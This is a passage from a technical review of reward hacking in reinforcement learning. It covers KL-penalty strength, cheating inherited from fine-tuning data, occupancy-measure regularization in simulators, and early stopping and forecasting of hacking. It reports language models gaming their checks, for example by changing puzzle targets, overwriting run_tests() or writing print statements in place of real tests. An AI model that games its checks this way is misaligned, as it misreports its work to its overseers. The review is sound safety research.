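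These numbers are only illustrative. They are calculated as if the exploit were equally likely on every problem, and without accounting for parameter sharing, which evidently mattered in the real runs. They are also based on a log-ratio penalty subtracted from the raw reward. GRPO normalizes the rewards, so multiplying all of them by ten would change nothing. When half of the responses pass, normalization reduces the value of passing from 3 to 2, which lowers the threshold from 0.43 to about 0.29. But GRPO's own form of the penalty is weaker than the log-ratio, which raises the threshold to about 1.

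Values of β from different training programs are not directly comparable, because the programs may average over tokens differently. The formula treats a response as a single action, but language models write it one token at a time. Standard GRPO averages both the reward term and the penalty over the tokens of a response, so the averaging largely cancels out. If an implementation averages only the penalty, β has to be several hundred times larger to have the same effect on a response of several hundred tokens.

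Even the strongest penalty in UK AISI's experiments was weak by this standard. With normalized rewards and a log-ratio penalty of β = 0.1, an exploit that the reference policy uses once in 485 million responses could still take over on an unsolvable problem. The formula describes the end of training, so it is consistent with the slower hacking that Golechha and colleagues saw at higher values of β. Li and colleagues tested values up to β = 0.3, but with a tiny network that multiplies single digits. A proper test of the defense would need to use values from about 0.3 to 1 in a coding environment and measure how much the policy still learns.

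### A reference policy that already cheats

A stronger penalty would still depend on a good reference policy. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment with 1.2% contaminated training examples that Gupta and Joshi cite in their survey. In its arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file, and returns edited versions of both. It can therefore pass by solving the puzzle, changing the puzzle, or rewriting the test to accept anything. A separate program, hidden from training, checks whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

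Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with GRPO alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, and the other six got better at the puzzle. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up cheating in about 60% of its responses, always by changing the puzzle. For example, when it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

They then prepared models for reinforcement learning in a common way, by fine-tuning them on solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, about 15,600. In roughly 190 of these (about 1.2%), o4-mini had cheated when it could not find an answer.

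After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, two previously honest models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, began to exploit the test within 100 steps, and their cheating rates peaked at 80–90%. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its responses when it always chose the most likely next token. The cheating rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

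In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues held the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Hacking generally started earlier when more of the examples were cheats. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated in about 80% of its responses at all three levels. Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19% when 5% of the examples were cheats, and roughly half when 10% or 20% were.

Fine-tuning also determined how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct never did so after reinforcement learning alone. One would expect this if training mainly amplifies whichever successful behavior the starting model already produces.

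Khalifa and colleagues did not vary a KL penalty, so their results concern the starting policy and not the penalty. The results are still relevant because the starting policy is usually also the penalty's reference policy. If a fine-tuned model cheats 1.2% of the time on some puzzle, it can switch entirely to cheating with a KL divergence of only 4.4 nats. The average cheating rate may also understate the danger. Because o4-mini cheated on puzzles it could not solve, its examples may teach a model to cheat mainly on hard puzzles, where the model rarely finds an honest solution. If it solves such a puzzle 0.1% of the time and cheats 1.2% of the time, the best policy under any KL penalty still cheats 12 times for every honest solution.

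Developers could instead measure the divergence from the model before fine-tuning. The penalty would then discourage the exploit again, but it would also discourage everything useful that the model had learned from the examples. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples and repeated the same training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the policy solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other defense they tried. Removing those examples requires checking the true answer, but only once for each example, before reinforcement learning begins.

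### Why developers drop the penalty or keep it

Developers disagree about whether a KL penalty belongs in training with programmatic rewards. UK AISI notes that the open training recipes for the DeepSeek and Kimi models include a KL penalty or a nearly equivalent term, while DAPO leaves it out by default. The leading American companies have not said publicly whether they use one to train their current models.

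One argument for dropping the penalty is that its original purpose was to keep a learned reward model accurate, and a program that compares a number with the right answer stays accurate when the writing style changes. A model that is learning to reason at length may also have to move far from where it started, and the penalty can hold it back, as it did the smaller policy in Ackermann and colleagues' rule-based runs. UK AISI cites a 2025 study by Vassoyan and colleagues in which a KL term making up only 1% of the loss constrained exploration. Dropping the penalty also saves computation, since the reference model no longer has to process every response.

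Developers often keep the penalty for reasons unrelated to hacking. It helps keep the policy's output readable, and Shah and colleagues found that a correctly implemented penalty can make training more stable and improve results on other tasks.

In theory, removing the KL penalty weakens protection when the harness has an exploit, because the objective no longer favors the reference policy's mix of honest and hacked passes. But a penalty coefficient (β) of 0.001 did not preserve that mix in Wong and colleagues' runs, and the smaller Olmo model hacked about as much at 0.02 as at 0. Lowering β from such values to zero therefore probably removes little protection. Developers who want the penalty to contain exploits would need a much larger β, which would slow learning on every problem, including those with sound tests. Repairing the harness avoids this slowdown, but only works for exploits that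 developers have found.

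## Does staying close to reference behavior help in simulators?

Staying close to reference behavior can prevent reward hacking in a simulator, even when the reward contains no noise. In four simulated tasks, policies trained on a flawed reward alone did far worse than the reference policy, while policies trained with a well-tuned penalty for diverging from the reference policy outperformed it. The most effective penalties compared the situations the two policies reached rather than the actions they chose.

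A simulator's designers may reward the wrong thing even when it models the world correctly, or its physics may be wrong, so that an impossible movement earns a reward. The evidence on staying close to reference behavior is much stronger for wrong reward formulas than for wrong physics.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

One simulator in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) models cars merging onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars. In ordinary driving, commutes get shorter as average speed rises. But a policy trained on the proxy learns to stop a car on the on-ramp forever. Highway traffic then stays fast because no cars merge, while the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive.

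The definition of hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, a later version of the work that Laidlaw and colleagues presented at a 2025 conference, fits this case. It uses the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state s taking each action a:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ)·E[Σ γᵗ·1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}]

Here t counts time steps and γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. A policy's average reward is the average of the reward function over μ_π. Let Z be the true reward and Z̃ the proxy reward, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Their correlation is

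r = E[Z̃·Z], averaged over μ_ref

Under the earlier definition, a proxy is reasonable if r is positive, and optimizing it counts as hacking if the true reward falls below that of the reference policy. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw described the reference policy as the behavior designers had in mind when they wrote the reward or, for a learned reward, the behavior that supplied the data.

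This definition leads to a guarantee. Let G̃ be a policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy and G its gain in true reward, both in standard deviations. Then

G ≥ (1/r)·[G̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures:

χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

The proof uses Z̃ − rZ, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Under the reference policy, it has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from μ_ref to μ_π can shift its mean by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So G̃ − rG is at most √(1 − r²)·√χ², and rearranging gives the bound.

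Suppose r = 0.5 and χ² = 1. The proxy reward can then rise by at most 1 standard deviation, and the penalty term is 0.87. A proxy gain of 0.95 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.17, but with a proxy gain of 0.8 the true reward could fall. The largest true gain the bound guarantees at this divergence is 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 at r = 0.9 and 0.05 at r = 0.1.

The bound uses χ² divergence instead of KL because a correlation limits only the variance of the error, and the average of a quantity with known variance can change a lot even when the KL divergence is small. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, making a one-in-a-billion score a million times more likely produced a KL divergence of only 0.014 nats but a χ² divergence of about 1,000.

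The guarantee covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy sometimes produces. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments where a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero. Optimizing the bound would still prevent hacking in those environments, but the safest choice would be to keep the reference policy.

### Why visited states matter more than actions

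A standard KL penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but a small change in actions can have a large effect. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car on a coastal highway beside a cliff. The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road, while the proxy rewards a quick arrival. A single sharp turn can send the car over the cliff.

Suppose that each trip has 1,000 steps, that the reference policy makes the fatal turn once in a million steps, and that the trained policy makes it once in a hundred. The two policies choose nearly the same actions, so the KL divergence between their action choices averages only 0.008 nats per step over the trip. A harmless habit that adds 0.1 nats at every step, such as braking slightly early, would produce a KL divergence twelve times as large. But the trained car spends about 90% of its time at the bottom of the cliff, compared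 with 0.05% for the reference car. If we divide the states into only "on the road" and "off the road", the KL divergence between the occupancy measures is 6.5 nats and the χ² divergence is about 1,600.

An action penalty strong enough to prevent the crash would also prevent most useful changes in driving. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this trade-off can be arbitrarily bad. In some environments, a policy whose actions barely diverge from the reference policy's loses nearly all the true reward, while every optimal policy is very far from the reference policy.

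Changing the penalty formula does not solve the problem. A further theorem covers every penalty in a broad family that includes KL and χ², with any increasing scale. For each one, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalized objective but gets less true reward than the reference policy. In the proof, the policy doubles the reference policy's small probability of leaving one state for a worse one. This change in actions can be as small as you like, but the policy still spends about a third more time in the worse state.

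When a language model answers a single prompt, each sequence of tokens leads to its own state, so the KL divergence is the same whether we compare actions or occupancy measures. The usual KL penalty for chatbots therefore already has the advantage of comparing occupancy measures, but the exploits described in earlier sections occurred despite it. For robots, the two divergences generally differ, because their environments are often random and different actions can lead to the same state.

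### Results in four simulators

A realistic simulator has too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence by training a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the trained policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs d = ln(μ_π/μ_ref), which is large where the trained policy goes much more often than the reference policy. For a KL penalty of strength λ, the reward becomes R̃ − λ·d, where R̃ is the proxy reward. The χ² version replaces d with a multiple of eᵈ, which gives a much larger penalty where d is large. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

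Besides the highway, they tested three tasks:

- **Tomatoes.** A robot in a small grid world should water tomatoes, but when it stands at a sprinkler it perceives every tomato as watered. The reference policy is a good one with 10% random actions.
- **Glucose.** A policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes. The true reward measures health risk, but the proxy prioritizes the cost of treatment. The reference policy imitates an established insulin controller.
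- **Pandemic.** A policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost. The reference policy imitates hand-written strategies and those of real governments.

On the highway, the reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving. The table gives the true reward (higher is better). Each figure is the median of five runs at the penalty strength that gave the most true reward. The figures for occupancy penalties come from the better of two versions, one that compares states and actions together and one that compares states alone.

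| Training method | Tomatoes | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.86 | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | 2.35 | −57.4 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| Proxy reward, stopped at the best moment | 6.82 | −2.24 | −78.3 | −9.18 |
| KL penalty on actions | 6.33 | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| χ² penalty on actions | 6.24 | −1.29 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
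| KL penalty on occupancy | 7.62 | −1.25 | −48.9 | −10.24 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | 9.17 | −1.15 | −47.5 | −10.68 |
| True reward | 8.54 | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, hacking was severe in every task. Penalties on actions prevented it, but in the glucose and pandemic tasks the policy ended up about as good as the reference policy or slightly worse. Penalties on occupancy allowed real improvement. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the χ² version closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic task, neither version closed more than about a fifth of it. (In the tomato task, the χ² policy even beat the one trained on the true reward, which evidently had not reached the optimum.)

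Penalizing divergence in occupancy instead of actions mattered more than replacing KL with χ². In the highway simulator, however, even the action penalties worked nearly as well as the occupancy penalties.

Occupancy divergence was also a better warning sign of hacking than action divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues split their training runs into segments and checked whether the policy was hacking in each. In the glucose task, a randomly chosen segment with hacking had a larger occupancy divergence than a randomly chosen one without hacking 99% of the time, compared with 79% for action divergence.

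These results depend on the right penalty strength, which was chosen for the table using the true reward, an option developers don't have. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest picking the strength at which the divergence falls most sharply compared with the next weaker setting. With a KL penalty on states and actions together, policies trained at that strength still beat the reference policy in three tasks, but the glucose policy scored −182,000, far below the reference policy's −72,600. With a KL penalty on actions, the rule led to a strength that allowed hacking in all four tasks.

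### Regularization without noise

Every proxy in these four simulators is a fixed function of the state and action. A car stopped on the ramp raises the average speed in the same way every time, and the sprinkler always makes the tomatoes look watered. The penalties still worked, so regularization can help even when the proxy isn't noisy. The proof of the bound also covers this case, because it counts any mismatch between the proxy and the true reward as error, whether or not the mismatch repeats.

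Success depends on the reference policy and the exploit. The reference policy must be competent, because the penalty holds the trained policy near it. If the reference is close to optimal, the bound implies that a policy with a positive guarantee is also close to optimal. The weaker reference in the pandemic simulator limited performance, and even the best penalized policy did far worse than a policy trained on the true reward.

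For staying close to the reference policy to help, the exploit must also take the system to states that the policy rarely visits. For example, a reference policy that imitates human drivers seldom parks on an on-ramp.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

The method of Laidlaw and colleagues trains on one proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy. For each policy, an imagined adversary picks the worst of these functions, and training maximizes the resulting score:

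max over π of min over R of J(π, R)

J(π, R) is the policy's average reward under R. The adversary's choice has an exact solution. In the notation used above, the policy's worst possible gain in true reward is

r·G̃ − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − G̃²)

This bound resembles the earlier one, but it subtracts the squared proxy gain from the divergence, because some of the change in behavior must have gone into raising the proxy and less of it can have gone into error. With r = 0.5, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.5, the earlier bound allows a loss of 0.73 standard deviations and the new one a loss of 0.5. Both bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, those whose proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²), so the new bound measures the possible damage more accurately but does not show any additional policies to be safe.

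Liu and colleagues also found that Laidlaw's discriminator was undertrained. Policies could still reach states that the reference policy never visited, where the penalty should be largest. In the tomato task, more discriminator training cut the time spent in such states and actions from about 2.5 steps in 10,000 to 0.3, and the max-min method cut it to 0.1.

The table compares true rewards in their experiments. Their reference policies scored differently from those in the earlier table, so the figures are comparable only within this table.

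| Training method | Tomatoes | Traffic | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.96 | −1,004 | −79.7 | −12.01 |
| Laidlaw's method | 9.10 | −666 | −49.7 | −12.84 |
| Laidlaw's method, more discriminator training | 7.96 | −799 | −48.3 | −11.06 |
| Max-min | 8.24 | −750 | −48.2 | −11.01 |
| Linear max-min | – | −675 | – | −9.90 |

Max-min training gave more true reward than Laidlaw's original method in the glucose and pandemic tasks and less in the other two. The linear version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and the strictness of a lockdown, so the adversary can change only the weights. It did best in the pandemic task, and designers can see from the adversary's weights which parts of the reward are most open to exploitation.

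The improvement was clearer in the worst case. When both methods assumed the same correlation, the worst-case score rose from −51,300 to −268 in the traffic task, from −292,000 to −63 in the pandemic task and from −255 to −1.7 in the glucose task, measured in standard deviations of the reward. But the reference policy scores zero on this scale, and every max-min policy's worst-case score was negative, so the theory never guaranteed an improvement over the reference policy, even where the true reward did improve.

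The method also requires an assumed value of r. Of nine values between 0.1 and 0.9, only 0.3 and 0.4 gave policies better than the reference policy in the traffic task. In the glucose task, only values of 0.7 and above did. Liu and colleagues chose r by the worst-case score, which developers can calculate without knowing the true reward. Each of their choices in these four tasks gave a policy that beat the reference policy. They also suggest estimating r by measuring the true reward on a sample of the reference policy's behavior.

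### When the physics is wrong

None of these experiments included a physics bug. In theory, a χ² penalty works well against such bugs, because a physically impossible movement should be extremely rare in sensible reference behavior.

In the earlier robot example, an honest gait earned 10 points and a physics bug earned 300. Suppose the reference policy walks in 1% of its runs, stands still in nearly all the others, and triggers the bug once per 100 million walking runs. A KL penalty needed a β of about 21 to contain the bug, and at that β the robot would still walk in only 1.6% of runs. If we instead subtract λ·√χ² with λ = 0.1, treating each run as a single choice, the best policy walks in almost every run and triggers the bug in about 3 runs per million. The χ² penalty on very rare behavior is large enough to outweigh even a huge reward.

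Staying close to the reference policy would also block a legitimate gait that the policy almost never produced, so the reference policy must already walk sometimes rather than move at random.

This protection is weaker in practice when the reference policy never triggers the bug. The proxy and the true reward can then agree perfectly on everything the reference policy does. Their correlation r is then 1, and the penalty strength that the theory recommends, which is proportional to √(1 − r²), is zero. A designer who estimated r from reference runs could wrongly conclude that the reward needed no penalty. The theorem excludes the bug only by assuming that the trained policy never goes where the reference policy has not been.

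The discriminator is also a learned model, and it has no reference examples of the bug to learn from. Liu and colleagues detected no unvisited states in the glucose and pandemic tasks, and say that their discriminator may have failed to recognize rare events. Laidlaw and colleagues cap the discriminator's effect on the reward to keep training stable, so a bug that yields enough reward could outweigh the largest possible penalty.

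Roboticists have used a related technique, called a motion prior, to keep simulated movement natural. In *AMP* (2021), Peng and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell a simulated character's movements from recorded motion, and rewarded the character for movements that looked like the recordings. Designers often add many hand-tuned reward terms to discourage movements that work only in simulation. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022), Escontrela and colleagues replaced those terms with a motion prior learned from a few seconds of German shepherd motion capture. The resulting policy walked efficiently on a real four-legged robot.

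Success on a real robot is stronger evidence than a high score in the simulator that may contain the bug. A motion prior should discourage the hard impacts that some legged robots have used to exploit simulated contact, because those impacts don't look like normal walking. It offers less protection against a flaw that leaves the movement looking natural. For example, if the simulated floor has too much grip, a robot can walk just like the recorded dog and still slip on a real floor. Varying the simulator's friction during training addresses that flaw more directly.

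Some tasks have no suitable reference behavior. For example, there are no recordings of how a newly evolved soft robot should move, and a policy that starts from random actions is not worth staying close to. For such cases, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy that hacked, then trained a new one with a reward for being different from it. With occupancy measures based on states and actions, the new policy did better than the reference policy in the traffic task, scoring −1,070, and slightly worse than it in the tomato task, scoring 5.59. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, it avoided the worst of the hacking but still did clearly worse than the reference policy. This method requires developers to find a hack first, and it does not stop the new policy from finding a different one.

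## Can training be stopped before hacking begins?

Developers can sometimes stop training before hacking begins, but only if the true reward rises before it falls and they can detect the turning point with a measure other than the flawed score. The true reward often does rise first when the score comes from a learned judge. When it comes from a test harness, there may be only a few dozen useful training steps before hacking begins. Stopping in time also doesn't remove the exploit, so it is still there in the next run.

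### Finding the turning point

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward rose to a peak before it fell, which left time to stop. Some reward models produce no such peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which proxy reward models were used to pick the best of several responses, and the true reward fell as soon as the number of responses began to increase, so the best policy was the original one.

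Developers can't tell from the proxy reward when true performance has peaked, because the proxy keeps rising afterward. They need a second measurement that doesn't share the flaw the policy is exploiting. Held-out problems aren't enough if they run through the same harness, because a submission that can overwrite its checker will pass those too. A stronger judge can also share a flaw. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained on reasoning judges also fooled the gold judge that researchers had held back for evaluation, reaching an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

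The stopping rule can be simple if the measurement is trusted. *EvalStop* (2026) ends a run after several consecutive declines on a separate evaluation and keeps the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy from earlier in training. Detecting a decline late then wastes computation but does not ruin the policy. In simulations, the rule wrongly ended 1.5% of healthy runs. However, the simulated declines followed Gao and colleagues' curves, so they provide little evidence about sudden collapses.

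In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use a reward model that compresses each response into a short internal description. They found that the descriptions of hacked responses lie far from those of the starting model's responses, so they flag a response if an ordinary one would have less than a 1% chance of being that far away. A rising share of flagged responses is the signal to stop training. This signal is separate from the reward model's score, but it depends on hacked responses looking unusual, so it would probably miss an exploit that the starting model already produces often.

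### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turning point with geometry. They plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its occupancy measure. In a system with finitely many states and actions, these points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each corner is a policy that never randomizes. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of its coordinates, so each reward function defines one direction in which reward rises fastest.

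Suppose training starts inside the polytope and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and can go no further in that direction. It then moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

A small example shows both stages. An assistant receives two equally common kinds of request. It checks its facts with probability x on the first kind and writes a long answer with probability y on the second. The proxy gives 2 points for checking and 1 for a long answer, for a total of 2x + y. Users also value checking at 2 points, but they dislike long answers, which lose 1 point, so the true reward is 2x − y. The angle between the two rewards is 53°.

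Training starts at x = y = 0.5 and raises x twice as fast as y. Once x reaches 1, only y can grow. The last column shows what would happen if users liked length and the true reward were x + 2y.

| Stage | x | y | Proxy reward | True reward if users dislike length | True reward if users like length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
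| End of training | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If users dislike length, training should stop at the second row. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that finds this point without measuring the true reward, provided that developers know an upper limit θ on the angle between the two rewards. A step raises every reward within θ of the proxy if the step's own direction is less than 90° − θ from the proxy. Training should therefore stop before the first step for which

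ΔJ / ‖Δμ‖ < ‖R̃‖ · sin θ

Here ΔJ is the step's gain in proxy reward, ‖Δμ‖ is the distance between the old and new occupancy measures, and ‖R̃‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, excluding any part that no policy change can affect. In the example, the proxy's length is √5 ≈ 2.24. The first stage gains 2.24 points per unit of distance and the second gains 1. With θ = 53°, the threshold is 1.79, so training stops when x reaches its limit.

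The proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path. So once a step fails the test, all later steps fail it too, and the risk of a downturn grows as training continues. The rule's stopping point also has the best worst-case result of any point on that path.

The last column shows the drawback of this caution. A true reward of x + 2y is only 37° from the proxy, so it is also within the 53° limit. The rule stops at the same point and loses a third of the gain that full training would have brought. With too small an angle limit, the rule can fail to stop training when it should. At θ = 20°, the threshold falls to 0.76, and training continues to the end even if users dislike length.

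Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a cliff to avoid. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but it reduced the true reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the type of world. In about four-fifths of the cases, the true reward would not have fallen anyway, so stopping early could only reduce it.

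They suggest using the stopping point to learn more about the true reward. If developers can consult an expensive but accurate source, such as expert judgment, they can correct the proxy, lower θ and resume training. In theory, repeating this leads to the best policy for the true reward.

The geometry doesn't require a noisy reward, so the rule also covers deterministic bugs. But it guarantees only that the true reward hasn't fallen. Suppose x is now the probability that a simulated robot walks when it could stand still, worth 10 points, and y is the probability that it triggers a physics bug when it has the chance, worth 300. The bug has no true value, so the angle is about 88°. Starting again from x = y = 0.5, training raises y to 1 but x only to 0.52 before the rule stops it. The true reward has increased slightly, but the robot now triggers the bug at every opportunity.

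A language model has far too many possible states for developers to compute these distances exactly, and they rarely know the angle.

### Gradual declines and sudden changes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied how hacking depends on a policy's capability. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in four of those five the change was abrupt.

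The highway-merging task described earlier was one of the abrupt cases. Small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other traffic, and only networks above a certain size learned to stop the merging car. A developer extrapolating from small networks would have had no warning of this change.

These jumps occurred between networks of different sizes, not between steps of one run. When Pan and colleagues varied training time in Riverraid, with a reward that penalized jerky movement too little, the true reward rose with the proxy at first and declined later. Early stopping can avoid that decline, but a stopping point tuned on a small network may be wrong for a larger one.

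Riverraid also had a simulator bug. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Some policies used the bug to freeze the plane at the start of the level while the simulator's clock kept running, which earned them a high score for doing nothing.

The correlation between the proxy and the true reward was a weak warning sign of hacking. In most of the tasks, it was lower after training than early on but still clearly positive, even where the policy was hacking.

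Pan and colleagues then tested whether detectors could identify bad policies by measuring how differently a policy and a trusted one would act in the same situations. No detector worked well on every task. In the pandemic task, the spread between the largest and smallest differences was a good signal, with a randomly chosen bad policy scoring higher than an acceptable one 88% of the time. The average difference was close to chance, at 45% or 60% depending on the distance measure. In a traffic task where the proxy counted only speeds near the merge, the average was the better signal (75% against 57%). Each test involved only 10 to 23 policies. These detectors compare actions, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that actions are a weaker warning sign than the states a policy visits.

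### Hacking that fails, recedes and returns

With a test harness, even the amount of attempted hacking can be misleading. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) ran the evaluator-overwriting experiment that Gupta and Joshi list. They trained Phi-4-mini (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. As in Wong and colleagues' environment, a submission could replace run_tests(), and the prompt never suggested doing so.

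Both models went through three phases. In roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the models had written real checks that their own solutions could not pass. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. After that, they returned to rewriting the tests and succeeded, now using print statements that checked nothing. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for each model.

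A developer who looked at the hacking rate around step 20 would have seen it falling and might have concluded that the problem was going away. By the end of the 200 steps, Phi hacked in 99.9% of its responses and Llama in 78.9%. Wu and Tang also tested the models without access to the test function, so that only real solutions could pass. Phi solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without that access. Llama solved 1.9%, compared with 6.8%.

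The length of the honest phase depended on how often honest work earned a reward. When given easier problems, Phi kept solving them and never returned to hacking, while Llama solved fewer and still returned to it. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct responses could influence each training step. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made both models return to hacking sooner. Wong and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced hard problems with easier ones.

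For the same loophole, hacking began after about 25 steps here and after 80 to 100 in the December experiments with Qwen3-4B. Developers therefore can't assume that a number of steps that is safe for one model is safe for another.

### Warning signs inside the policy

Wu and Tang also looked for a signal in the models' internal activations. They took pairs of sentences, one describing a shortcut and the other honest work, and used the average difference in activations between them as a direction. Responses containing hacks scored much higher along this direction than other responses. But the score rose with the hacking rate rather than before it, so it detected hacking without forecasting it. The score was more useful as a training penalty, which cut the final hacking rate to 24.9% for Phi and 15.1% for Llama.

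In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found a signal that appears earlier. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming-contest problems, using an incomplete set of tests and a harness with the same three holes as the one in UK AISI's experiments. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of hacked solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Two other language models graded the answers. The signal, a warning score, is the share of hacked solutions for which the model answered all three questions well.

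The score passed 0.35 around step 124. Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues define as at least 25% of responses in two consecutive evaluations, began around step 164. The score also provided information that the current hacking rate did not. Among checkpoints where the score was high but fewer than 5% of responses were hacks, the hacking rate had risen to an average of 37% after 20 steps. Beigi and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the results, so the 40-step lead may not carry over to other runs.

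Even this warning came after the best stopping point. The share of solutions that passed the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and eventually fell to 0.12. Before outright hacking spread, the policy had begun to write solutions that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. A developer with the complete tests could have stopped at the peak. Waiting for the warning score would have meant stopping about 24 steps late, and waiting for sustained hacking about 64 steps late.

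### Forecasting hacking before a run starts

*SimHack* forecasts the onset of hacking before the planned run starts. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. The forecast requires samples from the untrained model and a few lower-compute runs in the same environment.

The simulator does not model the network's parameters. For each training problem, it tracks the probabilities that a response will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws responses from these probabilities and then updates them:

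Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ)·Sₜ + β(Bₜ)

Sₜ contains the probabilities for all problems, and Bₜ is the batch of simulated responses. The α term strengthens or weakens behavior that is already present, and the β term adds new tendencies. Both terms let a successful hack on one problem make hacking more likely on the others. The program applies the update to log-odds instead of probabilities. The cheaper runs supply the data for fitting α and β. Repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets, because chance affects when a policy first finds an exploit.

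In the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to 10 runs of Qwen3-0.6B and used it to predict the results of eight training setups for the larger Qwen3-4B. The setups differed in the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem. They then ran each setup 10 times to check the predictions. They also compared SimHack with a method that takes more compute, which used five real runs of a setup to predict the other five.

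| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across setups | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss on the early-onset estimate (lower is better) | 0.079 | 0.083 |

Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one setup, which uses a lower learning rate. Probably none of its runs reached the onset, in which case the scoring assigns them all the final step. Without that setup, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

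The last row matters most for early stopping, because a developer who stops at the predicted median will be too late in about half of all runs. A safer target is a step that 80% of runs reach before hacking begins. SimHack was hardly better than five real runs at estimating this step, and it was worse in three of the eight setups. With 32 responses per problem, its loss was almost four times as high.

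The forecasts were more useful for choosing between setups. The researchers designed several new orderings of the training problems and used the simulator to select four. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones, and the policies solved slightly more problems honestly before it began. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, made hacking begin earlier, possibly because the hard problems are then grouped late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the exploit. Sampling more responses per problem also tended to make hacking begin earlier, since a rare exploit turns up sooner. A higher hacking rate in the untrained model did not reliably mean an earlier onset.

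The 10 small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so forecasting saves computation once a developer wants to compare three or more setups. SimHack requires the planned run to draw on the same pool of problems as the small runs. Developers must also already have a detector for the exploit, so SimHack cannot warn of a bug that nobody has found, and developers who can detect a bug may be able to fix it instead. The tests covered two loopholes and two small models from one family.

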